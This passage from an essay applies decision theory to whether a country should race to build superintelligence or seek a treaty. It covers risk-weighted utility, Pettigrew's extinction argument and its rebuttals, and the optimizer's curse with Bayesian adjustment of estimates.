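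Risk aversion has a larger effect on how likely the rival must be to pause too for pausing to be the better choice. If losing is as bad as winning is good and D is nine times W, squared weights lower that required chance from 44% to 15% when q is 20%, and from 100% to 44% when q is 10%. But if the rival is certain to build, racing remains the better choice at any level of risk aversion.

Fear of the rival can cancel the effect of risk aversion in other cases. In the earlier example, racing gives the country a 60% chance of finishing first and a 20% risk of catastrophe, while slowing down alone gives it 40% and 10%. The country should slow down if a safe future led by the rival is worth more than 0.55, on a scale where catastrophe is 0 and its own safe victory is 1. Squared weights lower this threshold to 0.37. But if the country thinks the rival's victory would be as bad as catastrophe, it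 should race whatever its attitude to risk, because racing gives it a 48% chance of its own safe victory, the only outcome it wants, and slowing down gives it 36%.

The theory does not prevent fanaticism. If Pascal squared his probability of one in 10 quadrillion, he would give the payoff a weight of one in 10³² and refuse the mugger's offer of 1,000 quadrillion happy days. But the mugger could still persuade him by offering more than 10³² happy days.

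Zhao, in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, argues that people should consider each choice as part of a series of decisions. If someone had to choose between 30 years and the coin toss for each of 100 patients, and took the coin toss every time, the chance of saving fewer years in total than by always choosing the 30 years would be less than one in 50,000. All but the most risk-averse people would therefore prefer a policy of maximizing expected value. This argument is good for medicine or road safety but much weaker for superintelligence, because the losses from one catastrophe could exceed everything a government gained from its other decisions, and there might be no later decisions to make up for it.

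### When extinction is not the worst outcome

In the cases considered so far, risk aversion has mostly favored restraint because catastrophe was the worst possible outcome. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, considers futures worse than extinction. He challenges longtermism, the view that the most urgent priorities are to secure a long future for humanity and make it a good one.

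In Pettigrew's model, a long happy future lasts a billion years, with 10 billion people alive at any time, and is worth 10¹⁹ years of excellent life. A long miserable future is as bad as the happy one is good. He puts the chance of the happy future at one in 100,000, the miserable one at one in 10 million and extinction within a century at one in 100. Almost all the remaining probability goes to a middling future worth 10¹¹ years of excellent life. A donation that lowered the chance of extinction by one in 100,000 would make the happy and miserable futures more likely in the same proportion. Since the happy one is 100 times as likely, the donation would raise expected value by about a billion years of excellent life.

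Squared weights reverse this. The miserable future counts at about twice its probability, while the happy future counts at one part in 100,000 of its probability. Misery therefore has about 2,000 times as much influence on the result as happiness, so raising the chance of extinction becomes an improvement. Pettigrew presents the argument as a challenge to longtermism, not as a case for hastening extinction. The argument also depends on a very small probability. If someone ignored any chance below one in a million, they would leave out the miserable future but keep the happy one, and the conclusion would no longer follow.

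To justify being so risk-averse on humanity's behalf, Pettigrew suggests that people whose choices affect others should combine the risk attitudes of everyone affected and give extra weight to the cautious. His example is a lead hiker who must decide whether to keep climbing in bad weather while roped to companions who would rather turn back.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, explain the intuition that the hiker should turn back differently. They find it more natural to appeal to a duty not to expose people to significant risks of harm without their consent, though they do not claim that this duty exists. Such a duty would also explain why a surgeon seems free to perform a risky but promising operation on a consenting patient without first finding out the patient's general attitude to risk. They see little reason for anyone other than legal proxies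 and elected representatives to adopt other people's risk attitudes. That exception would include a government deciding whether to race, but not the head of an AI company.

They also doubt that anyone can follow Pettigrew's rule when a decision affects who will be born. Suppose a couple could have a child now or a different child later. The first would have an even chance of a very happy or a very unhappy life and would grow up cautious. The second would certainly be content but would grow up to love risk. The rule favors waiting if they have the first child and not waiting if they have the second, so either choice turns out to be wrong. Mogensen, in *Respect for others’ risk attitudes and the long-run future*, likewise finds no known way of combining risk attitudes that both respects them and works when the population can change.

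In their last reply, Kowalczyk and Venkatesh accept the risk aversion but reject the conclusion. They argue that someone who dreads a miserable future can work against its causes, such as permanent totalitarianism, and that this would do more good than ending humanity, for the same reduction in misery. Hastening extinction could even make misery more likely, because people would not agree to die out, and the remaining methods, such as war, might leave survivors in a terrible world.

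The same reply applies to AI. A risk-averse official who fears a future worse than extinction needs to know whether racing or a treaty makes that future more likely, and estimates of extinction risk do not show this.

### Why the best-looking option disappoints

Suppose racing and attempting a treaty are each worth 0, and an analyst estimates each independently, with an equal chance of being 10 too high or 10 too low. Each estimate is right on average. But the analyst recommends the option with the higher estimate, and three times out of four at least one estimate is +10. The recommended option therefore has an average estimate of +5, although its true value is 0.

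Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, showed that people who take estimates at face value and choose the option with the highest one should expect disappointment, even if no estimate is biased. In 2007 they corrected some of their simulated figures, but still found that disappointment is larger when the options' true values are closer together. The 2024 simulation of a race with China found a difference of only 0.03 between racing and standing back, so there is reason to doubt its ranking of those two options.

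The curse gets worse as the number of options grows. If an official compares 20 equally good treaty designs, and the estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 5, the best-looking design will on average seem about 9 better than it is. Comparing that design with a single estimate for racing would unfairly favor the treaty, just as comparing the best-looking of 20 racing strategies with a single treaty would unfairly favor racing.

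The usual remedy is to pull each estimate towards a prior, meaning what one would have expected before making the estimate. Muehlhauser (2011), in *The optimizer's curse and how to beat it*, recommends choosing by these adjusted values instead of the raw ones. If both the prior and the errors follow a normal distribution, the adjusted value is

prior + [S²/(S² + E²)] × (estimate − prior),

where S is the standard deviation of the prior and E that of the estimate's error. The larger the error, the less the estimate counts.

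Adjusting estimates toward a prior never changes the order of two options that have the same prior and equally reliable estimates, but it can if one estimate is less reliable. Suppose the prior for both options has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 10. If a treaty attempt looks worth 20 with a typical error of 20, and racing looks worth 10 with a typical error of 5, the adjusted values are 4 for the treaty attempt and 8 for racing.

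Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell, made a similar argument to donors in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). He thought that people who gave on the basis of explicit expected-value formulas were often making a fundamental mistake. *My notes on why we can’t take expected value estimates* summarizes his view that any method that relies on rough estimates without preferring the better-grounded ones is flawed, and that a proper adjustment is usually too hard to write down as a formula. Such an adjustment also gives Pascal a reason to refuse the mugger in Pascal's mugging, since an enormous promise with almost no evidence behind it should barely change his beliefs.

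GiveWell's *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* says that the shakier of two estimates deserves less weight even after someone has tried to adjust for the uncertainty. The impatient Bayesian in Ellsberg's dialogue would object that this counts the same doubt twice. The extra discount is easier to defend if people tend to adjust too little.

Karnofsky's adjustment shrinks estimates of danger as well as estimates of benefit, so it can weaken the case for caution about AI. Suppose racing looks worth −35 with a typical error of 20, and a treaty attempt looks worth −10 with a typical error of 5. With the same prior as before, racing rises to −7 and the treaty attempt only to −8, which makes racing slightly better. The official has discounted the evidence of catastrophe because it is weak. That is reasonable only if 0 was a sensible starting estimate for a race to superintelligence, and people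 who expect such a race to end badly would deny that it was.

The prior matters most when the evidence is weak. In the example where the treaty attempt fell from 20 to 4, raising its prior from 0 to anything above 5 would again put it ahead of racing. Gelman notes in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that Smith and Winkler's paper and a similar one of his own both used hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which can estimate the prior from a group of comparable options. A charity evaluator can use the results of many past programs, but a government has no set of earlier superintelligence races or AI treaties to learn from and would have to choose between looser comparisons, such as arms races and arms-control treaties.

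Coverage Critic's *The optimizer’s curse wrong-way reductions* (2019) calls the Bayesian remedy a "wrong-way reduction" because it replaces a hard problem with one that is at least as hard. An official who uses the remedy for AI has to defend a prior instead of an estimate.

The errors in the two estimates are also probably correlated. If alignment is harder than the analyst thinks, racing is worse than it looks, and so is a treaty attempt that might fail and return both countries to the race. Part of the error is therefore common to both options and cancels when they are compared, so adjusting each estimate separately, as in these examples, can overcorrect. Estimating the difference between the two policies directly and shrinking that estimate is better, though it requires a judgment about how far a treaty would change the risk.
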